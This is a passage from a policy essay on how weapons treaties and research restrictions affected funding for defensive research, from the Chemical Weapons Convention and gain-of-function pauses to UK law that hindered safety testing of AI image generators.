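In an appendix to the hearings, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee attributes the complacency warning to Weinberger "and others" and calls it "frankly a bit mystifying", but gives no reason. The writer may have been thinking that the treaty expressly permits defence, but that would not address the warning, which was about how officials would behave once they felt safe. The appendix adds that the fear persisted, so the Clinton administration agreed to a condition on defence. People who thought the worry baseless accepted new duties as a concession to sceptics.

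Some opponents thought the treaty was already reducing spending on defence. The day before the vote, Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, claimed that Pentagon spending on chemical defence was falling largely because officials anticipated the treaty's benefits. He gave no figures, but according to GAO's 1996 audit, spending on chemical and biological defence fell by about a third in constant dollars, from about $750 million in fiscal 1992 to $504 million in 1995.

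Moore's explanation is possible but unproven. The timing fits, since the treaty opened for signature in January 1993. But the end of the Cold War was also shrinking the whole defence budget, though less steeply, and spending in 1992 may have been unusually high because the services were replacing what they had used or found inadequate in the Gulf War.

The Center for Security Policy, a group that campaigned against ratification, made a similar argument about civilians. Its paper *The Case Against The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned of a "placebo effect" that would worsen the neglect of civil defence. The paper cited a newspaper report that Washington was still unprepared two years after terrorists released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The United States had not joined the treaty during those two years, so the report was evidence of neglect but not of a placebo effect. The Center preferred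 a rival bill, and its list of that bill's highlights includes criminal penalties and sanctions but no new money for masks or detectors.

### What Condition 11 required

At the start of Condition 11, the U.S. Senate (1997) gave its opinion that American forces were inadequately equipped, organised, trained and exercised for chemical and biological defence, and that they relied too heavily on reservists with less training and older equipment. It blamed a "de-emphasis" of these defences within the executive branch and the armed forces. The United States was not yet a party to the CWC during the years described, and the Senate did not say that the prospect of the treaty had caused the neglect.

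The Secretary of Defense had to take the actions necessary for American forces to carry out their regional war plans under chemical or biological attack. The Senate specified that this meant keeping key ports and airfields working, flying combat aircraft from bases in the region, and manoeuvring large ground units. He and the Secretary of State also had to open discussions with allies about their own preparations and report on them within a year.

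The third duty required the Secretary to keep the Army Chemical School under the oversight of a general. A general can argue for the school when the Army divides its money, although that doesn't guarantee that the school will get any. The Army was about to move the school from Fort McClellan in Alabama to Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, and the Senate added its opinion that the move should not disrupt training and that the specialised training facility in Alabama should stay open until the replacement worked. The concern was reasonable, since the Army had closed the school once before, in the 1970s.

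The last duty was an annual report from the President to Congress, starting on 1 January 1998. It had to cover the previous fiscal year and the next three, and include:

- a proposed solution to each deficiency in GAO's 1996 audit;
- a detailed summary of budgets for research, development and testing;
- spending on research and equipment, broken down by programme, department and agency;
- vaccine stocks and the country's capacity to make more;
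- progress on detectors, protective clothing, training and plans for protecting cities.

This commitment to defence was specific enough that a senator could compare planned research spending with what the Pentagon later spent and see which of GAO's criticisms remained unanswered.

Yet Condition 11 did not set a minimum budget. The Senate declared its conditions binding on the President, but it did not require defences to improve before the United States joined the treaty. The day after the vote, Clinton (1997) certified in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* that he had met eight conditions. Condition 11 was not among them, because it concerned what the government would do later. Senators who relied on it would have to enforce it through the budget.

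Another condition could have held back defensive research. Under Condition 4, the United States could not begin new research mainly intended to improve the OPCW's verification system, including its detection equipment and methods of chemical analysis, until it had agreed to share the costs with the organisation. The Senate allowed purely national monitoring projects to continue. It wanted to stop other countries from getting American research free, but the rule made it harder to start the kind of work that a treaty with inspectors might be expected to stimulate. This shows how the verification and bargaining channels can conflict, since sceptics may demand more money for protection while restricting money for inspection.

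### The budgets after 1997

The table combines GAO's totals with later Pentagon figures, some of which cover only research, so the figures for fiscal 1994 to 2003 are not all measured on the same basis.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Chemical and biological defence, constant dollars | About $750m |
| 1995 | Same | $504m |
| 2000 | Research, development and testing | $390m |
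| 2001 | Same | $392m |
| 2002 | Same, as requested in June 2001 | $508m |
| 2003 | Research, development and purchases | Just under $1.1bn |
| 2004 | Same, as requested | More than $1.1bn |

The research figures for 2000 to 2002 come from the Department of Defense's *CBDP Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001). The 2004 figure, a request $35 million higher than the year before, comes from Government Executive's *Pentagon report outlines chemical, biological defense needs* (2003). Part of the jump between 2002 and 2003 occurs because the later totals include equipment purchases.

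In its annual report of March 2000, the Department of Defense itself attributed continued purchases of new equipment largely to the Quadrennial Defense Review of May 1997, a general study of what the armed forces needed. That review recommended an extra $1 billion for countering weapons of mass destruction over fiscal 1999 to 2003. Chemical and biological defence received $732 million of it, or about $146 million a year. The department had also added $380 million for research on biological defence and vaccines over fiscal 2000 to 2005.

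The review appeared less than a month after the Senate's vote. Congress had ordered it in 1996, and Pentagon staff had been working on it for months, so Condition 11 cannot have prompted it. The condition might have influenced the final figure, since the administration had just promised senators better defences and the review gave it a convenient way to show good faith. The Pentagon's explanation does not settle this, because officials could credit the review for money that political pressure had helped to secure.

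Both sums were additions to planned spending. If the earlier plan had been for a decline, some of the extra money would only have prevented it. Research funding was almost flat between 2000 and 2001, a small cut after inflation, even after three years of reports under Condition 11.

The Pentagon asked for 30 per cent more research money in June 2001, before the September attacks that explain much of the later federal spending on biological defence. The request came four years after the treaty vote, so Condition 11 is unlikely to have prompted it. The Pentagon set aside part of the June budget for testing and demonstrating new equipment, to address shortcomings it had reported to Congress in 1992, after the Gulf War.

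### Other causes of the increase

Much of what Condition 11 required was already in place, though the condition added detail and a wider audience. In a 1993 law, Congress had told the Pentagon to consolidate its chemical and biological defence programmes and to report on plans for improving readiness. The Pentagon was submitting these reports before the Senate voted on the treaty, and it still cited the 1993 law when it reported on its budget for fiscal 2003. The President also sent Congress a separate report under the condition, the White House's *Chemical and biological weapons defense*.

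The 1993 reform may have affected spending more directly. It moved research and equipment money from many separate service accounts into central ones, and the Pentagon credited the law with eliminating duplicate programmes and focusing funds on its priorities. A service chief could no longer easily cut a detector project to pay for something else. The reform did less to stop Army commanders from spending operating money on base maintenance, because the new accounts covered only research and purchases. Consolidation also makes budgets from before and after the reform harder to compare, because the older spending is scattered across many accounts and historians may miss some of it.

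In December 1993, more than three years before Condition 11, the Pentagon also announced an initiative to prepare American forces for enemies with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. GAO reported in 2000 that Congress had increased funding for this work since the announcement, though some committees had doubts about how the Pentagon was managing it.

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on subway trains in Tokyo. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, used government documents, press coverage and interviews with nine participants to trace how the Clinton administration came to fund large civilian programmes against biological terrorism. She found that few people in Washington had connected terrorists with biological weapons at the end of the Cold War, and that those who believed in the threat later cited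 the Tokyo attack as proof.

Wright thinks the fear was exaggerated. She cites a study of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century, which found only five cases of use or attempted use by terrorists. Her history explains civilian programmes better than it explains military masks and detectors, but the Senate was clearly responding to some of the same fears, because Condition 11 cites a 1996 law on preparing American cities for such attacks.

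She also argues that the word "bioterrorism" sounds especially offensive because it refers to weapons that governments have banned. If so, the BWC may have helped raise defensive spending in the 1990s by making the threat seem more shocking, even though British ministers had cited the same treaty when they cut spending in the 1970s. This effect would be very hard to measure.

Condition 11 probably contributed a little to the increase by giving sympathetic officials an argument for more money and Congress a way to check on them, but larger causes were already at work. The evidence against the treaty's critics is firmer. Moore had predicted that the Pentagon would move money out of chemical defence once the treaty was in force, and over the next six years it did not, at least in research and equipment as a whole. The combined budgets do not show whether funding shifted from chemical to biological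 research.

The reporting duties did not protect the programme indefinitely either. Legislators can learn from a complete account of the budget that research is suffering and still not fund it. In its 2016 report to Congress, the programme warned that reduced defence spending would limit its ability to develop and buy equipment, according to Homeland Security Today.

### Detecting nuclear tests

The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 by 80 votes to 19. The safeguards that accompanied it mostly supported weapons work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better ways to detect violations and monitor foreign nuclear work. Only the detection and monitoring counted as defensive research in the sense used here.

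Funding for detection had begun earlier. In 1959, while diplomats in Geneva were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, the Pentagon started Project Vela to find ways to identify explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth estimates that funding for American seismology rose about thirtyfold between 1959 and 1961. The project paid for a network of about 120 standard seismograph stations around the world. It also built satellites to detect explosions in space, and the first pair went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the treaty entered into force.

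The prospect of a ban probably caused this increase in seismology funding. Negotiators could not agree on a complete ban without knowing whether instruments could distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, and seismologists had previously received little military money. The Pentagon would have wanted to monitor Soviet tests even without a treaty, but it had done so for a decade without spending on this scale. Most of the increase came before the Senate demanded safeguards, so the need for verification explains it better than the bargain of 1963 does. The treaty that governments eventually signed did not cover underground tests, which the seismographs were meant to detect.

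### Clearing mines

The Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, opened for signature in December 1997 and entered into force in March 1999. Unlike the BWC and the CWC, it requires members to repair the damage the weapon has left. They must clear the mined areas they control within ten years, unless they get an extension, and report on their progress every year. Members able to help others are supposed to do so. All members may keep a small number of mines for developing detectors and training deminers.

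Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by the campaign that promoted the treaty, put international funding for mine action at roughly $140 million in 1997, $240 million in 2001 and $340 million in 2003. The early figures may be too low, because the survey began only in 1999 and donors' records improved over time. Much of the rise after 2001 was due to Afghanistan, where the fall of the Taliban opened the country to large aid programmes. The increase of about 70 per cent between 1997 and 2001 is therefore the better measure of the treaty's possible effect.

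Even that increase was not entirely due to the treaty. The United States was one of the largest donors but refused to join. It could have been responding to the publicity around the ban, to allies that had joined, or to the injuries that mines were causing. Many of the same people also campaigned for both the treaty and mine clearance, so donors might have increased their contributions even if the treaty had failed.

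Mine clearance is a limited guide to defensive research. Most of the money pays people to find and destroy mines, teach villagers to avoid them and help survivors, all of which a government can fund without improving mine detectors. Still, disgust at the weapon did not stop donors from paying for protection against it, as with the senators who preferred defensive equipment to nerve-gas shells.

### Mirror life

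The newest case is mirror life, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by molecular shape. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away.

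The scientists urged colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support attempts, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They have also called for research on countermeasures, though they doubted that countermeasures alone could contain mirror bacteria spreading through the environment. Some of this research can be done without the bacteria. For example, a laboratory can make a mirror version of a single protein, which cannot reproduce, and test whether antibodies recognise it. The line between defensive research and work towards creating the bacteria is less clear for tools that would help with both, such as the molecular machinery for making mirror proteins in quantity.

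The most visible spending so far has been philanthropic. Donors support the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has brought scientists and officials together at conferences in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks and where research should stop. These meetings could lead to a programme of countermeasures, but they are not evidence that money for detectors or treatments has followed the warning.

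This case also can't easily reveal a lulling effect yet. Defensive research on mirror bacteria barely existed before the warning, so there was little for a prohibition to cut, and almost any grant would count as an increase. A better test will come if the restraint holds for ten years and the danger begins to seem remote, because funders will then have to decide whether to keep paying for protection against an organism that nobody is openly trying to build.

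### Which features mattered

The cases where budgets rose share four features: a separately named budget, a duty to report, an institution that stood to gain, and a visible threat. Looking only at successes would make all four seem important, so the next table adds the American and British cuts in biological defence. It leaves out mirror life because that case is too recent.

| Case | Named budget | Reporting duty | Institution with a stake | Visible threat | Defensive funding |
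|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological defence after 1969 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but under reorganisation | No | Fell |
| British biological defence after 1972 | Kept secret | None in public | Yes, until 1979 | No | Fell |
| Detection of nuclear tests around 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rose |
| American chemical and biological defence after 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rose |
| Mine clearance after 1997 | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rose |

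The American cut in funding for defensive research after 1969 is the most useful comparison, because it happened even though the research had a named budget, a yearly review for the president and a laboratory with jobs at stake. These protections may still have limited the cut, since funding fell much further in Britain, where the budget was secret.

Only the visible threat matches the outcome in every row. Five cases are too few to prove much, and it is easier to call a threat visible after a government has paid to counter it. But the pattern fits the recovery of chemical defence after the 1973 war in the Middle East and the surge in biological defence after the anthrax letters. No new ban set off either increase. If a visible threat can raise spending without a ban, a ban deserves less credit for an increase that follows both.

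Another reason these successes may not be repeated is that sceptics can demand money for defence only when somebody needs their votes. The US Senate approved the CWC with seven votes more than the required two-thirds, and Moore had rated its chances at no better than even the day before. President Nixon, by contrast, gave up biological weapons by announcement. When the BWC reached the Senate in December 1974, senators approved it unanimously, and nobody had to promise money for detectors or vaccines to win their support.

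## Statistical studies of research under restriction

Scholars have measured the output of defensive research by counting scientific papers before and after a restriction, usually comparing the change with that in a field the restriction did not affect. Paper counts are a crude measure, since one paper may describe a vaccine and another a minor laboratory technique, but together with budget records they help to show whether the same funding still produces as much research.

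### American rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law prevented him. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it passed two stricter laws, the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002. Laboratories that keep select agents must now register and accept inspections, and the Attorney General's office screens their staff. An exemption in the laws allows approved laboratories to continue defensive research.

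Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined whether the laws had harmed research on anthrax and the Ebola virus, both covered by the rules. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. They found an overall stimulus to research after 2002, with more papers, authors and newcomers each year. Collaboration between organisations also grew, and the feared concentration of work in a few gatekeeper institutions did not occur.

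The study also found two negative effects. Authors left select-agent research faster than before, which did not happen in the control field, and each paper cost much more. The table shows cost per paper, converted from the figures for papers per million dollars that Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, took from the study.

| Organism | Papers per $1m before 2002 | Papers per $1m after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
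|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper also rose in the control field, so the rules were not the only cause. After adjusting for that increase, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The number of anthrax papers grew even though each dollar produced fewer of them, so funding must have grown more than fivefold. This resembles the earlier model in which unit cost rises, except that fear of another attack was also increasing spending.

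The rules probably caused only part of the extra cost. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal work in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. These objections are fair, although Morse had a reason to defend the rules, since he worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and had co-chaired the committee behind the original ones.

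A further problem with the control is that research on *Klebsiella* was exempt from the rules but also missed the surge in biodefence money. A field that suddenly receives several times its usual funding may spend it less efficiently, because it has to build laboratories and train newcomers before publishing. The comparison cannot separate this effect from the effect of regulation. A better control would be an organism that received biodefence money but stayed off the list.

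Surveys give more direct evidence that regulation used up research money. About 40 per cent of select-agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had to pay for required security upgrades out of research funds, and over 20 per cent said the rules were affecting their collaborations. In a later survey that Morse cites, however, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

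A count of papers per dollar would miss some losses. Berger (2018), in *Opportunity cost case studies BSAT regulations and DURC policies*, asked institutions about the rules' indirect costs, such as abandoned projects and lost training. Other scientists have suggested that curators destroyed many collections of microbes when the rules were introduced rather than register them. Morse replies that nobody knows how many collections were already disappearing for lack of money.

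The costs may also be hard to reverse. In 2012 the government began requiring extra security for the most dangerous select agents, which it calls Tier 1. According to *Trimming tiers*, officials have changed that group only twice, each time adding an organism, and have published no criteria for removing one. An agent can therefore stay expensive to study even after a vaccine or treatment has made it less dangerous.

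The Scientist reported on the study under the headline *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, which fits the cost figures but not the growth in papers, authors and collaboration. The evidence suggests that the rules made defensive research more expensive while the government was willing to pay for it. A field with a fixed budget would probably have shrunk.

### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial experiments make a pathogen more dangerous, usually to find out whether the same changes could happen naturally. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes the work of Troy Sutton, an influenza researcher who found that the H7N9 bird flu virus sometimes spread between ferrets in adjacent cages and picked up mutations as it did. In 2018 he proposed to insert those mutations into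 the virus and test how well it infected ferrets. If the mutations made it more infectious, public health laboratories could watch for them in wild viruses, but the experiment might also create a more dangerous virus.

On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (MERS and SARS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) HHS, the federal health department, stopped work under contracts and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

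The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, excluded tests of naturally occurring viruses from its funding pause unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous, according to its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) stresses the word "urgently", since necessary work did not qualify if it could wait for a new policy.

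Four days after the announcement, NIH sent 18 stop orders to 14 institutions. At a meeting that week, Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said her order covered projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). The pause was not supposed to cover surveillance of natural viruses, so if her account is right, the order went further than the policy required.

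The MERS projects were a harder case. Ordinary mice do not become ill with MERS, so researchers were adapting the virus to mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines. The pause covered this work because it makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, even though the mammal is a mouse and the purpose is defensive. KBIA (2014) reported that Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist, questioned whether it was wise to stop the work when there was an outbreak and no small animal model. NIH exempted the MERS mouse studies about two months later.

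When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then the NIH director, told the *New York Times* that it had covered 21 projects and that his agency had made exceptions for 10, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 remained stopped. There seems to be no official count of how many of the 21 were vaccine or surveillance projects. The exceptions suggest that officials found an urgent defensive purpose in nearly half, but some of the others may have had a defensive purpose that was not urgent.

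Vaccine researchers also did work close to what the government's pause restricted. *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* (Ping et al., 2015) states that all the experiments were finished before the pause was announced. This doesn't prove that the pause would have stopped the work, but the researchers evidently expected readers to ask whether it applied.

These are project counts and testimony, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of research output. They also provide little information about total funding. NIH could spend the money withheld from a flu experiment on another flu project, so defensive funding may not have fallen.

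*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the government ended the pause by introducing case-by-case review. In 2023 nearly two dozen virologists still described a retreat from sensitive experiments across the profession, according to the NZ Herald, and some had stopped proposing such work because government reviews were slow and opaque. That summer American officials also ended a $125 million programme to collect animal viruses abroad, after two senior Republican senators demanded it. The programme collected viruses rather than enhancing them, so its end suggests that stigma had spread to related work. However, some biosecurity experts thought that collecting viruses was itself dangerous, so ending the programme was not clearly a loss to defence.

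### The 2025 order and its replacement

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 about why the new American rules are controversial. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

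The breadth of the definition may explain the tuberculosis projects. It covers, among other outcomes, making a microbe resistant to useful treatments. Researchers developing an antibiotic routinely let bacteria evolve resistance to it in the laboratory to learn how the drug will fail before patients depend on it.

The permanent policy followed in July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that meets two tests. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of these seven outcomes:

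- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making an agent resistant to treatment or better able to evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or large losses to farming. The 2012 policy on hazardous research used a similar list of effects but applied it to 15 named agents, while the new one covers any microorganism that can harm people, animals, plants or property.

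The policy states that it does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, but a footnote adds that the benefit to countermeasures "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". Defensive purpose is therefore one consideration in deciding whether the ban applies, whereas the BWC's exemption for protective work on agents requires no such weighing. A scientist who wants to know whether a vaccine would still work against a plausible mutation has to persuade reviewers that the experiment falls outside the definition.

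An independent review body is to decide such borderline cases, normally within 90 days. Expedited reviews for emergencies and national security should take no more than 30 days. Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden results can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A university facing that penalty might well cancel a project that reviewers would have approved.

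The timetable has prolonged the suspensions. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects stay paused until the agency has its own rules. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027. A tuberculosis project stopped in the summer of 2025 could wait about a year and a half before anyone assesses whether it was dangerous.

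### Did the restrictions hit defence?

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the 2026 policy is meant to deter all research on infectious disease. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. During the earlier pause, the Congressional Research Service reported a similar concern that a badly defined ban might cover modifying seasonal flu for vaccine research.

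A study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers some support for this worry. Its analysts examined publications from 2000 to mid-2022 and found that scientists use the same procedures to strengthen and to weaken pathogens, often in the same study. Weakening a virus is one way to make a vaccine. The analysts concluded that future rules would affect both kinds of work. A rule written around outcomes, like the 2026 policy, could in principle distinguish them better than one written around methods.

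Supporters of the restrictions reply that the most dangerous experiments never protected anyone. In NIH's *NSABB Public Comment* (2014), a co-founder of a project that had sequenced more than 10,000 flu viruses wrote that gain-of-function research had created dangerous strains that would never occur in nature, and that he saw no evidence of benefit. Adam, Magee and colleagues reviewed the research's proposed uses in surveillance and preparation in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017), and concluded that the benefits had "yet to materialize".

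That conclusion needs a caveat, because restrictions on the research probably explain part of the shortage of results. Flu researchers had stopped the work voluntarily for most of 2012, and the federal pause began in October 2014. By June 2017, when the review appeared, one or the other restriction had been in force for about two-thirds of the time since January 2012, although some experiments continued abroad or under exemptions.

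Epstein's "No Blue Sky" principle is a better argument for restraint. If a pathogen would almost certainly never arise in nature, building it to prepare for it creates the only realistic route to an outbreak. Under federal rules from 2013, officials could fund work on an enhanced flu virus only if the virus could arise naturally, but the 2024 policy dropped this requirement. The principle does not settle cases like H7N9, where scientists disagree about how the virus is likely to evolve.

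The 2026 policy has defenders too. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the end of experiments that adapted bird flu to mammals, and approves of reviewing borderline work because no list could foresee every hazard. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya presented the prohibition as a way to protect American lives. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter control, is less satisfied because he thinks the wording is so uncertain that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly.

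Supporters and critics of the restrictions are largely talking about different experiments. Supporters usually have transmissible bird flu in mind, while critics point to work on tuberculosis, antibodies and mice with MERS. Both may be right, in which case the damage to defence came mainly from which experiments officials chose to restrict and how long they took to correct mistakes.

### Stem cells and guns

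Two American cases from outside weapons research have more thorough statistics. In the first, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research on 9 August 2001 to cell lines that already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern used citations to track how American and foreign scientists built on earlier discoveries, with other research as a control. American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level.

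Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the later recovery, presumably because they could more easily obtain other money and cell lines. The result depends on how well the comparison predicts what Americans would have published without the limits. Funding and output are also unusually easy to tell apart in this case, because federal spending on the research rose from zero under a policy that held the research back.

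In 1996 Congress adopted the Dickey Amendment, which barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not prohibit research, but Congress also cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the amount the CDC had spent on firearm studies the year before. Officials took this as a warning against funding such research. CDC funding for the subject fell by about 96 per cent over the following decade and a half, according to Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group that campaigned for gun control.

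Stark and Shah (2017), in *JAMA*, used the number of deaths from each leading cause in the United States to predict its federal research funding and publications between 2004 and 2015. Research on gun violence received $22 million, 1.6 per cent of the predicted $1.4 billion, and produced 4.5 per cent of the predicted papers. The study has no figures from before the Dickey Amendment of 1996, so it cannot show how much of the gap the amendment caused. Deaths are also a poor guide to research budgets. Research on falls, for example, received even less money relative to the deaths they caused.

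Later events are stronger evidence about the cause. In 2018 Congress clarified that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but it provided no dedicated money until the 2020 budget, which gave the CDC and NIH $25 million between them. The Dickey Amendment remained law throughout, so its text had never required the CDC to abandon the subject, and clarifying it was not enough to restore funding.

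Newer studies use more careful comparison groups. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) examined the China Initiative, a 2018 American policy that complicated research collaboration with China. They compared Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the policy cut the first group's yearly citations by 6 per cent, a loss of quality that a count of papers could miss.

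*Science under Threat?* (2026) examines American economics research under political pressure since 2025. American output fell relative to Britain's, mainly in papers on gender, race or the environment, but the difference from other subjects was imprecisely estimated (p = 0.056). A comparison of American universities that depended more on federal money with those that depended less found no significant difference between subjects. If political pressure caused the decline, it may have affected researchers whose funding was at little risk.

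### Money, output and artificial intelligence

| Restriction | Funding | Research volume |
|---|---|---|
| Select-agent laws, 2001–02 | Rose more than fivefold for anthrax | Rose, with far fewer papers per dollar |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Stopped for covered experiments; effect on total defensive funding unknown | 11 of 21 projects stayed stopped; output unmeasured |
| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | Suspended for 40 projects | Unmeasured |
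| Stem cell limits, 2001 | Federal money rose from nothing | 35–40% below expectation, mostly until 2003 |
| Dickey Amendment, 1996 | Almost disappeared at the CDC | 4.5% of the level predicted from deaths |

Only the gun case shows a restriction followed by a large, lasting cut in funding for a whole subject. It is most relevant to public bodies that study AI on small budgets and depend on a legislature's goodwill. Officials there might drop a lawful evaluation of dangerous capabilities if they thought it would lead legislators to cut their budget. This risk is smaller for a company that pays for its own safety research.

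The select-agent figures apply less directly to AI. Much of the cost of regulated biology comes from guards, sealed rooms and animals, while researchers can repeat many AI tests cheaply on a computer. Screening staff, securing a model's weights and getting legal advice would still cost money. Small university groups would feel those costs more than large developers, as the stem cell recovery suggests. A two-year shortfall would also do more harm in AI, where developers may replace the model under study within months.

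The gain-of-function rules work through federal grants and contracts. An equivalent rule for AI would restrict publicly funded academics more than companies that use their own money, so it could weaken outside scrutiny of the most capable systems.

The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research, even the use of software to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that officials will monitor the field instead. The funding ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent from such a design. A federally funded evaluator may therefore ask an AI system to design a more transmissible virus, but may not build the virus to test the design.

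## Cases in which AI restrictions stopped or slowed defensive work

American pathogen policy does not restrict most computer experiments, but testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse images can be illegal. If the generator fails the test, the tester has made an illegal image. This is the most complete example so far of a restriction affecting people who wanted to defend against an AI capability. In other cases, the obstacles have been unclear research exemptions, companies' terms of service, and developers' decisions about who may use their models.

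### Why testers could not look for abuse images

Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child, and in 1994 Parliament extended it to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Lawyers quoted in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explain that this applies whether or not a real child was involved. A 2009 law covers images that look drawn or artificial, so a tester could not avoid the legal problem by asking for a less realistic picture. One of the lawyers thinks AI output increasingly falls between the two categories, which could make it unclear which offence applies.

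*Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, a provision later added to the 1978 Act, protects defendants who can prove that they needed to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer might argue that safety testing prevents crime, but only in court, after being charged. It would also have to prove that making the image was necessary, so few company lawyers would approve a testing programme that relied on this defence.

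UK officials accepted that the law hindered safety testing. The Home Office wrote in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

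The Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that finds and removes these images online, gave a similar account in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). It said testing was difficult because a tester who accidentally created criminal imagery would commit an offence. The charity and the ministers wanted the law changed, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the wording of the statute supports their account. They did not say how many tests developers had abandoned or never begun.

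Some testing continued. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced models, writes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies fell back on "indirect and imperfect methods". For instance, a tester can check separately whether a generator depicts children and whether it produces adult pornography. These checks cannot show whether a model that does both would combine them or whether a filter would prevent it.

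In the earlier model of research spending, this makes each unit of research less effective, so a company could spend as much on safety as before and learn less from it.

The number of abuse images that better testing would have prevented is much harder to estimate. The Internet Watch Foundation received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that depictions of children aged two or under rose from five to 92. Better and cheaper image generators could explain the growth even if testing did not fail, and the number of reports also depends on how hard people look for the material.

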